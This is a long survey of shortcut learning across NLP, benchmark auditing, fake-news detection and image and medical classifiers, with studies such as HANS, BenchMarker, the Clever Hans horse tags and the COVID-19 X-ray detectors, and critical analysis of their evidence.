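Some shortcuts involve comparing the two sentences, so a hypothesis-only test cannot detect them. In SNLI, 8.8% of the implied hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, a program that answers "implied" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis will be right in about 96% of those cases.

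*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set for checking whether models used such rules. It covers three rules, each a special case of the one before. The first is that a premise implies any sentence made from its words, the second that it implies any unbroken string of its words, and the third that it implies any complete clause or phrase within it. For each rule, the researchers generated 5,000 sentence pairs on which the rule gives the right answer and 5,000 on which it gives the wrong one.

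The models had been trained on MultiNLI. One was BERT, Google's 2018 language model, which was then among the best. It scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test.

| Rule | A pair on which it fails | MultiNLI training pairs for and against | BERT where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 | 16% |
| Unbroken string | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 | 4% |
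| Complete clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 | 16% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Where the rules gave the right answer, BERT scored between 95% and 99%. Three older models showed the same pattern, mostly in a more extreme form.

The sentences are artificial, and some are difficult for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was "implied" (75%) or "not implied" (77%), so they were evidently not following these rules.

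BERT's training data included few examples that would have taught it to abandon the rules. Only 261 MultiNLI pairs contradicted the broadest rule, and about half of those had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule that negation signals contradiction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT got nearly every test pair right, but it had partly learned the templates. In another run, they left out the passive sentences whose hypotheses do follow and kept those whose hypotheses do not. BERT then got none of the omitted kind right.

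Word matching had already misled reading comprehension programs. SQuAD contains 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer appears word for word in its paragraph. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) appended to the paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. Asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading program correctly answered John Elway. After the researchers added a sentence saying that Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the program answered Jeff Dean.

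A program produced these sentences by changing names, numbers and adjectives in the question, inventing an answer of the right type and turning the result into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The F1 score here measures how far the words of a model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer, and its average across 16 published models fell from 75% to 36%.

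That figure exaggerates the models' disadvantage compared with people, because the procedure tried up to five sentences on each model and kept the most damaging one. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, partly because a person who answers five versions of a question has more chances to make a mistake. With one randomly chosen sentence, the models averaged about 47%, a loss of nearly 29 points, while people lost 3.4 points.

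### The argument test

In 2019, a model's near-human score on a test of argument turned out to depend on word choice. Each question in the test gives a claim and a reason, and asks which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

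*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, reports that a language model based on short word sequences scored close to chance on the test set, and concludes that words and phrases alone are not enough to solve the task. But BERT's best run later scored 77%, only three points below the average for people without training. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious because the questions require knowledge that nobody had given BERT.

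They measured how useful a single word could be. The coverage $\xi$ of a word is the share of questions in which it appears in only one of the two warrants, and its productivity $\pi$ is the share of those in which that warrant is correct. Someone who picks the warrant with the word, and guesses in all other cases, is right with probability

$$\xi\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\xi).$$

The strongest single cue was the word "not". It applied to 64% of questions in the whole dataset (its coverage) and indicated the right answer in 61% of those (its productivity), so choosing by "not" where it applied and guessing elsewhere would score about 57%. On the test questions alone, its productivity was only 52%, and the same method would score about 51.5%. "Not" therefore cannot explain BERT's score by itself. BERT reached 71% in its best run when it saw only the warrants, so it must have combined many weaker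 cues.

Niven and Kao attribute the other six points to cues in the reasons and claims, because adding the reason raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two. The six-point total is unreliable because each score is the best of 20 runs and some runs failed to train.

Their main experiment is much stronger evidence. They added a copy of every question with the claim negated, so that the wrong warrant became the right one. Each warrant was then correct once and incorrect once, so any rule that used only the warrants would score exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original claims, averaged 50% on this version, with a best run of 53%.

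Even the balanced version still contained cues. When Niven and Kao also trained BERT on negated claims, its accuracy rose above chance again, which they attributed to patterns linking words in the claims to words in the warrants.

### Models that learn the annotator

A few workers often write most of a dataset, and a model can learn their individual habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA. BERT could often identify the most productive writers from the text alone, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five in CommonsenseQA. Adding the writer's identity to each question raised the model's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%.

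With a random split, the same people write the training and test questions. Geva and colleagues instead tested the model on questions by people whose work it had not seen. For each of five small groups of OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size. The largest drop comes from a test set of only about 44 questions, so that estimate is imprecise.

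The researchers tested whether those writers' questions were just harder. For each of the most productive writers, they moved between 10% and 30% of that writer's questions into the training set and removed an equal number of other questions. If the questions were inherently hard, this should have made little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both question collections, so familiarity with the writer mattered. On MultiNLI, accuracy barely changed, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and had 380 writers.

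Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test sets. This corrects the test score, but a model can still learn the training writers' habits, and the split cannot reveal a habit that most writers share, such as using "nobody" to write contradictions.

### When a partial-input test finds nothing

A low hypothesis-only score could mean that a dataset is sound, that the classifier was too weak, or that the surface cue depends on both sentences. The hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues detected no such cues in four of the ten datasets. Those were the four smallest, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so the model may have had too few examples to learn from.

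Feng and colleagues made their code-word dataset, where the giveaway requires both sentences, by adding letters to SNLI. One of three letters goes in the premise and one of three others in the hypothesis, and the combination determines the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | implied | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | implied | neutral |
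| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | implied |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so if the combinations are equally common, knowing one letter does not help at all.

Feng and colleagues also found a milder case in the real SNLI data. BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. With that extra word, it solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying and the extra word was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", and similar training examples described children smiling at a camera.

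Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word seems useless to people. But a person might also guess that a boy facing a camera is smiling. It is harder to tell a shortcut from a reasonable guess in large language models, which contain far more information about the world.

### Answering from the options alone

Multiple-choice questions are now a standard way to test language models, but models can often pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

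Reasoning in writing before answering improved the models' accuracy in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when they saw the question, but in only 15 when they didn't. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, a few models that answered directly did almost as well without the question as with it.

When a model answers correctly without seeing the question, the usual explanation is that the options contain artifacts, and sometimes they do. One question asked which item could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the engine, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

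But a model can also infer the missing question. An earlier study of the same problem, *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), found no evidence that models had memorised the answers and suggested that they might be using strategies of this kind. Balepur and colleagues read 180 samples of the reasoning three models wrote while answering ARC. Some relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements, looked for patterns among the options or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of cases where its answer was right and 9% of cases where its answer was wrong.

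They argue that a model's success without the question is therefore not always a flaw, because the model uses knowledge that the question was meant to test. A student with partial knowledge does something similar in an exam.

The 83% figure doesn't prove that guessing the question led to the right answer. A model could choose an option for a superficial reason and then write a question to fit it, and a question that fits the correct option will often resemble the original. The written reasoning passed several checks, including one of whether it mentioned hints the researchers had planted, but Balepur and colleagues treat it only as "soft evidence".

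### BenchMarker

Some of the same researchers turned this distinction into *BenchMarker*, a tool for checking benchmarks (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026). Three strong models see an item's options without seeing the question, then choose an answer and guess the question. Another model judges whether each guess means the same as the original. If the models mostly choose the right option but guess a different question, BenchMarker flags the item as having a shortcut. On 271 items that people had also labelled, the best judge model agreed with them 82% of the time.

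This greatly reduces the number of suspect questions. In TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts. Some of that reduction may come from memory. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions on the web, and a model that saw a question in training could recall it from the options. BenchMarker's shortcut test would count that recall as a legitimate inference, though BenchMarker checks separately for questions on the web.

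Shortcuts had little visible effect on results across the 12 benchmarks in the audit. Models given the full question were no more accurate on average on the flagged items than on the rest, and removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of ten models. Badly written questions had a larger effect. Removing every item that broke at least two of 19 rules for writing exam questions moved some models by up to two places in the ranking.

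BenchMarker also shows how a repair can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a test of college subjects, and has extra wrong options written by language models. The share of questions with an implausible wrong option rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. A model added the option "does not change" to one question whose answer was "zero", though the two meant the same thing. MMLU-Pro is therefore harder partly because it marks some correct answers wrong.

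### Fake news with a house style

In fake-news detection, a surface cue can lie outside the text itself. One widely used collection combines 21,417 genuine articles from Reuters with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Models routinely score about 99% on it. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that a classifier could score 100% using only the subject label attached to each article, because the genuine and fake articles had no labels in common.

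The text also contained cues to the label, since the word "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In a random split, 19% of the test articles also appeared in the training set. But removing the subject labels, the word "Reuters" and the duplicates lowered a simple word-based classifier's F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words the classifier relied on most, and its F1 was still 0.926.

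A difference in house style remained. Reuters articles used conventions such as "said" and the names of weekdays, while the fake ones mentioned videos, featured images and picture credits. Cleaning the text word by word cannot remove a difference this widespread. These data also cannot show whether a model judges truth or recognises the publisher, because all the genuine articles and none of the fake ones come from Reuters.

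Verma compared a word-based classifier with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, under increasingly different conditions. The figures are AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Test | Word-based classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Later articles | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| Articles with other subject labels | 0.9872 | 0.9654 |
| LIAR, a separate set of fact-checked statements | 0.5617 | 0.5691 |

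Testing on later articles revealed almost nothing, presumably because the publishers kept their styles. The third row looks reassuring only because AUC measures how well a model ranks articles and ignores its cutoff between real and fake. In that test, DistilBERT labelled nearly everything fake, and its F1 was 0.26. It had scored 0.9995 on held-out articles about the same subjects as the training data, which a developer would have used to choose a model. Part of the fall in F1 came from a lower share of fake articles in the new test, but after correcting for this, DistilBERT still scored only 0.69, against 0.94 for the simpler classifier.

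On LIAR, neither model was as accurate as a rule that labels every statement true. But LIAR's statements average 18 words and the articles average 415, so the change in format may explain some of the failure. A fairer test would use full-length articles from publishers that each produced both true and false stories.

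## 2016 onward: backgrounds, textures and hospital marks in image recognition

Photographs can carry a publisher's mark too. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two programs that recognised horses almost equally well in the 2007 edition of the PASCAL dataset. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes a picture by statistics of its small patches, and had an average precision of 80.5%. The other was a neural network, with an average precision of 81.6%.

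To find out which pixels had produced each answer, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. It works backwards from a program's output $f(x)$, dividing it at each step among the inputs that contributed to it, until every pixel $p$ has a share $R_p$ and the shares add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

The network's largest shares were on the horse. The older program's were in the bottom left-hand corner of the picture, on a copyright tag.

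Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, reported that about a fifth of the dataset's horse pictures had such a tag. When they removed the tag from a picture, the older program no longer classified it as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the program's answer changed from car to horse. These edits are better evidence than the heatmap because, like Pfungst's deliberate false cues, they change the suspect feature and leave almost everything else alone.

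The tag can't explain the whole score, since four-fifths of the horses had none. The older program also used riders and wooden hurdles. The neural network didn't use the tag, perhaps partly because in the 2015 experiment it had trained on the 2012 edition of the dataset. But by clustering the heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that it used a different shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the picture. The researchers had added the padding to make every picture square, and in aeroplane pictures it was mostly plain blue.

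### Cows on beaches and coyotes at night

The example of a program failing to recognise a cow on a beach comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They gave three photographs of cows to a commercial tagging service. It labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of the two photographs taken by the sea. These photographs only illustrate the problem, and the paper's evidence comes from camera traps.

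A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when it detects motion or heat, so its background hardly changes and no photographer chooses the view. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten places, then tested it on pictures taken at those places on other days and on pictures from nine new places.

| What the network saw | Error at familiar places | Error at new places |
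|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Animal only, cropped | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removed most of the background and halved the gap, from 22 points to 11. The error at new places was still more than double the error at familiar ones, so the background can't have been the only difficulty. New places also differed in lighting and camera angle, and some had a different type of camera.

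In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and edited the pictures to separate the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone were right 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. In one version, a black silhouette covered the object, so its outline could have helped. But the networks did about as well when copies of the background filled the whole box around the object.

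To check whether ordinary networks also use the background, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class, then onto one from a random class. Both versions contain the same traces of editing, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of a misleading background. The difference was 13 to 22 percentage points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 for networks trained on all of ImageNet. The researchers could not explain why the second group relied on backgrounds less, since neither its finer classes nor its larger training set seemed to be the reason.

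The paper's best-known figure is that 87.5% of objects could be "fooled" by a background, meaning that a search through many backgrounds found at least one that made the network name the background's class. This worst-case figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary photograph would mislead the network.

More accurate networks were better at using backgrounds and also less dependent on them. Across five designs trained on the nine classes, accuracy on backgrounds alone rose from 41.5% for the least accurate network to 45.7% for the most accurate, while the drop in accuracy from a misleading background shrank from 22 points to 13.

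Six years later the dependence had not gone away. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects from 918 classes onto 1,137 backgrounds, after software had painted over the original object in each. They also graded how badly object and background matched. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights $u_i$ for each class $i$, and similar classes have similar lists, so the distance between two classes is

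$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}.$$

Bersch and colleagues put this distance on the same scale for ten networks, then averaged it. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the worst-matched pairs than on the best-matched ones, and it fell in all 35 models they tested, including ones that had learned from captions.

Since the distances come from classifiers much like those under test, the result could be partly circular. Distances from image networks trained without labels gave the same decline, which eases that concern, but distances based on a dictionary's hierarchy of word meanings did not. The decline therefore depends on how alike two classes look to an image network, which can differ from how closely related they are. Accuracy fell only on average as the mismatch grew, and on some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than nature scenes, it rose.

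Some of the mistakes seem to happen late in the network's computation. In one model that processes an image as a grid of patches, many patches still indicated the right object when the final answer was wrong. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though only on the images used to develop the method.

### An elephant's skin on a cat

A network can also use the object itself but rely on different features than people would. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one thing and the surface of another. They used an algorithm called style transfer to repaint a photograph of an object, such as a cat, with a texture from another picture, such as elephant skin. The cat kept its contours, but its fine detail resembled the skin.

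They made 1,280 of these images in 16 categories and showed them to people and to four networks.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out the many answers, from both people and networks, that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

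The likely cause was in the dataset. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small for the outline of an animal, had the correct ImageNet class among its top five predictions 70% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. The patch network's score fell to 10% on this version. When a ResNet-50 was trained on the repainted images and its answer to a cue-conflict image matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 81% of the time, up from 22%, so the ResNet-50 design allows a network to use shape.

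Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test on three grounds. The texture pictures also contained colours and pieces of outline. The repainting covered the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the picture than shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

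Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Smoothing away texture left a ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the overall shape, left 83%. A 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object, left only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues concluded that the network relies mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of parts. The same network trained with a more modern procedure kept 62% on the 6 × 6 grid.

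The comparison between texture and shape is not quite fair either, because the edits were not equally severe. By the paper's measures, a smoothing filter of this kind left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network might lose much more than a fifth of its accuracy if all the texture were removed. Shuffling also adds straight edges that were not in the training images.

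The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. In both, an older network relied much more than people did on small details and much less on how those details fit together. The papers disagree about whether to call the details texture or local shape.

### Hospitals, drains and coloured stickers

In medical imaging, a network can use the place where an image was taken as a clue. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on X-rays from new ones. According to a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, the network had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that staff placed in the picture. It could then base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

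A made-up example shows how far that can take a model. Suppose that two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and that 40% of those from one and 2% of those from the other show pneumonia. About 95% of the pneumonia cases then come from the first hospital, but only 38% of the other X-rays do. A model that recognises the hospital and ignores the lungs has an AUC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.952 - 0.380) = 0.79,$$

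and an AUC of 0.5 within either hospital.

Signs of treatment in an image can also reveal the diagnosis. When air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses, doctors often insert a drain, which shows up on later X-rays. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) found that a network's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed, so the network performed worst on the patients for whom it would be most useful.

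The figures come from a summary in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), in which Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a newer model trained on X-rays and the text of medical reports. They attached 17 simple classifiers to successive stages of the model's image network and trained them to detect collapsed lung. The last classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without.

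The small gap is weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains. Each of the two groups appears to contain patients with and without a collapsed lung. If so, every X-ray in the first group has a drain, and a model that used only drains would score 0.5 in both. The test can therefore show that MedCLIP uses something other than drains, but not whether it also uses drains.

Pedersen and colleagues rely more on how the classifiers' confidence changes from stage to stage. It rose sharply at the thirteenth stage, which fits earlier work in which networks picked up small, localised shortcuts in their later layers. But real signs of disease might also emerge late. Confidence was also measured as distance from a 50% prediction in either direction, so it doesn't show whether a drain pushed the answer towards "collapsed". The labels are unreliable too. Of five X-rays the researchers inspected, three were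 listed as having no drain but had one. Another collection in the study included an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

One widely used set of skin photographs has a more obvious bias. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, retrieved 19,298 pictures of harmless skin lesions and 2,506 of cancerous ones. Coloured patches, used to calibrate colour, appeared in 46% of the harmless pictures and none of the cancerous ones. A model could therefore classify every picture containing a patch correctly just by detecting the patch.

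Worst-group accuracy would not expose the rule, because the group that matters, cancers with a patch, was empty. Nauta and colleagues filled it by cutting patches out of harmless pictures and pasting them into 361 test pictures of cancers, leaving out cases where the patch covered part of the lesion. They also used software to replace the patches in harmless pictures with artificial skin. Grey boxes would have been simpler, but the network had never seen them and might have reacted to the boxes themselves. As a check, the researchers painted artificial skin onto pictures that had no patch and looked at whether the predictions changed.

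The network classified images as harmless partly because they contained the patches, and adding patches to images of cancers significantly increased the number it missed. This mistake could happen in a clinic that uses patches to calibrate its pictures before anyone knows the diagnosis.

### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their data usually combined positive cases from one source with negative cases from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector and examined what it had learned.

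They began with two datasets. They modeled Dataset I on the published ones. Its 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and other web sources, and its 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. In Dataset II, both the 1,596 positives and the 96,270 negatives came from one region of Spain, which should have made the sources more alike.

A network trained on Dataset I did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half its performance on Dataset II. Performance also dropped sharply when a network was trained on Dataset II and tested on Dataset I, so taking all the X-rays from one region had not solved the problem.

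DeGrave and colleagues then tested two other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the network's complexity was not the cause. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently, since X-rays that appear in papers tend to show obvious cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

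Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the image edges, arrows left over from published figures, and the letters marking the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the sources.

To find more differences, the team trained a pair of networks to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and the reverse. The redrawing changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as real disease would, so a detector could have learned genuine signs. It also changed the side markers and image borders. The detectors reliably gave the redrawn X-rays the opposite diagnosis, but this result can't separate the effect of the lungs from that of the markers.

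Researchers edited X-rays one feature at a time to test what COVID-19 detectors responded to. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds far less. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they usually were in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds. Each of these results comes from only one or two X-rays, so they show that the detectors responded to the markers and the position of the shoulders, but not how strongly they responded on average.

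DeGrave and colleagues found that the external test had missed the difference in how patients were positioned because it occurred in both datasets. They also trained networks to identify a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed through the chest from the front or the back, and the networks could do this at both new and familiar hospitals. If men are more likely to test positive at both hospitals, or if both use the front view for sicker patients, a detector that relies on these clues will pass a test at the second hospital.

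DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of disease. This follows if shared shortcuts produced any of the half that survived, but the team did not measure how much of that half came from shortcuts.

### A correction that needs no second hospital

A developer may not have data from another hospital. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a way to predict the drop in performance from the original data alone. They assembled 13 datasets covering 207,487 patients, with X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge summaries.

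Their method is a partial-input test. It randomly rearranges the pixels of every image, the points of every heart tracing, or the words and letters of every document, then trains a new model on the result. No doctor could make a diagnosis from a scrambled X-ray, which retains only the proportions of light and dark. If the model still beats chance, Ong Ly and colleagues attribute its success to differences in equipment and settings, and subtract it:

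$$P_{\text{est}} = P_{\text{source}} - P_{\text{shuffled}} + 0.5,$$

where each $P$ is an AUC and 0.5 is chance.

| Training data | Held-out test | Shuffled | Estimate | Actual result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, X-rays | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert, X-rays | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| PTB-XL, heart tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
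| MIMIC-III, discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The held-out AUC was on average 0.20 higher than the AUC on outside data, and the paper's statement that ordinary testing overestimates performance by up to 20% comes from this gap. The corrected figure was on average 0.04 too low. For the heart tracings it was 0.18 too low, hardly more accurate than the uncorrected figure, and for CheXpert it was less accurate than the uncorrected figure.

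The formula assumes that nothing in the scrambled data is medically useful. That seems wrong for heart tracings, because scrambling preserves the heights of the peaks, and an enlarged heart muscle can produce unusually high peaks. The results fit this explanation. Models trained on scrambled data generally did no better than chance on scrambled data from elsewhere, but for heart tracings the AUC was 0.60, so some of the information carried over.

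The formula also assumes that a model trained on intact X-rays uses the light-and-dark clue as fully as a model that has no other clue. Scrambling destroys the shape and position of a side marker or a drain, so the method would miss much of what DeGrave and colleagues found. An estimate that is right on average may be so partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

### One name for many failures

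By 2020 researchers were using half a dozen names for failures of this kind, including covariate shift, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos and colleagues argued that these were one phenomenon, shortcut learning, and that animals and students show it too. They gave the example of rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint.

They explain it with a small experiment in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The possible decision rules form four levels, each contained in the one before:

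1. All rules, including useless ones. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, since moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that work on the training pictures. Some only fit those particular pictures and fail on new ones.
3. Rules that also work on a random held-out test. Judging by location does, and so does counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller.
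4. The intended rule, judging by shape, which also works when stars and moons appear in new places and sizes.

A shortcut is a rule that reaches the third level but not the fourth. The network learned to use location, which a convolutional network could not easily have done because it applies the same filters everywhere in a picture. The available shortcuts therefore depend on the model as well as the data.

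The common name helped researchers in different fields recognise one another's problems. The paper also adapted a rule from animal psychology, that researchers should never credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result. It did not supply a procedure. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that researchers were exploring many approaches "without a commonly accepted strategy", and hoped that a simple, general test would emerge.

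Their definition makes such a test hard to write, because whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on which new conditions the tester tries. A COVID-19 detector that relies on patient positioning would reach the fourth level if DeGrave's second dataset were the only new condition. They also recommend tests on which most current models struggle. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but a collection of them will make models look worse than they would under a typical change of conditions.

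### Simplicity bias

When two features predict the label equally well, average training error doesn't distinguish between them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argue that the usual training procedure favors the simpler one, sometimes ignoring all other features. They define a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces are needed to form the boundary between the two classes. A feature that separates the classes with one straight cut is simpler than one along which the classes alternate in five bands, which requires four.

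In their main experiment with images, each picture had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph underneath. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. After training, the researchers shuffled the digits among the test pictures, and the networks did no better than chance. When they shuffled the photographs instead, performance hardly changed, because the networks had ignored the photographs.

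In artificial data, the networks still used only the simple feature when it could give the right answer at most 95% of the time and each complex feature could give it every time. Combining several networks did not help, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it.

This is the most common explanation of why networks learn shortcuts, and it fits the cases above reasonably well, since a copyright tag or a metal token looks nearly the same in every picture and a horse or an infected lung does not. But Shah and colleagues tested it on data built for the purpose. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier studies used such data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Nobody can yet count the pieces in the boundary that separates grass from sand and compare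 that number with the one for cows and camels. Shah's measure of simplicity also differs from what Hermann and colleagues measured, a feature's availability, which depends on how strong its signal is.

Removing shortcuts would not remove every effect of the preference for simplicity. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that this preference can cause harm even when a dataset has equally large groups and no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples can be more complex for the model than another's.

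### Traces of the camera

Unlike the shortcuts above, the clues that Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied in *Invisible Shortcuts* can't be seen by people. Cameras and image software leave faint patterns in the pixels, and general-purpose image networks record them. A simple classifier that receives only a network's internal description of a picture can often predict the picture's compression level or the make of camera that took it.

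Stojnić and colleagues suspected that networks learn these traces because they help predict what a picture shows. In a large web collection, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken with longer lenses than pictures of plots of land. To test this, they randomly assigned one of 22 compression settings to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They recompressed a set percentage of the training pictures with their class's setting and the rest with a random one, and trained a new network for each percentage.

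The stronger the link, the more clearly the network's description reflected the compression setting, and the more easily a mismatched setting disrupted object recognition. With no link, the description barely reflected the setting. When the link was strong, accuracy on the original test pictures fell. But when the researchers recompressed the test pictures in the same way as the training pictures, accuracy rose with the strength of the link. A developer who had split such a dataset at random into training and test sets would have seen only the improvement.

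These artificial links were mostly much stronger than the natural one in ImageNet, and weak links did not noticeably reduce accuracy. For a more natural test, the researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million unaltered pictures from the web collection, so that camera settings and subject matter were strongly, moderately or weakly related. The network trained on the weakly related set recognised objects best, and differences between cameras generally disrupted it least.

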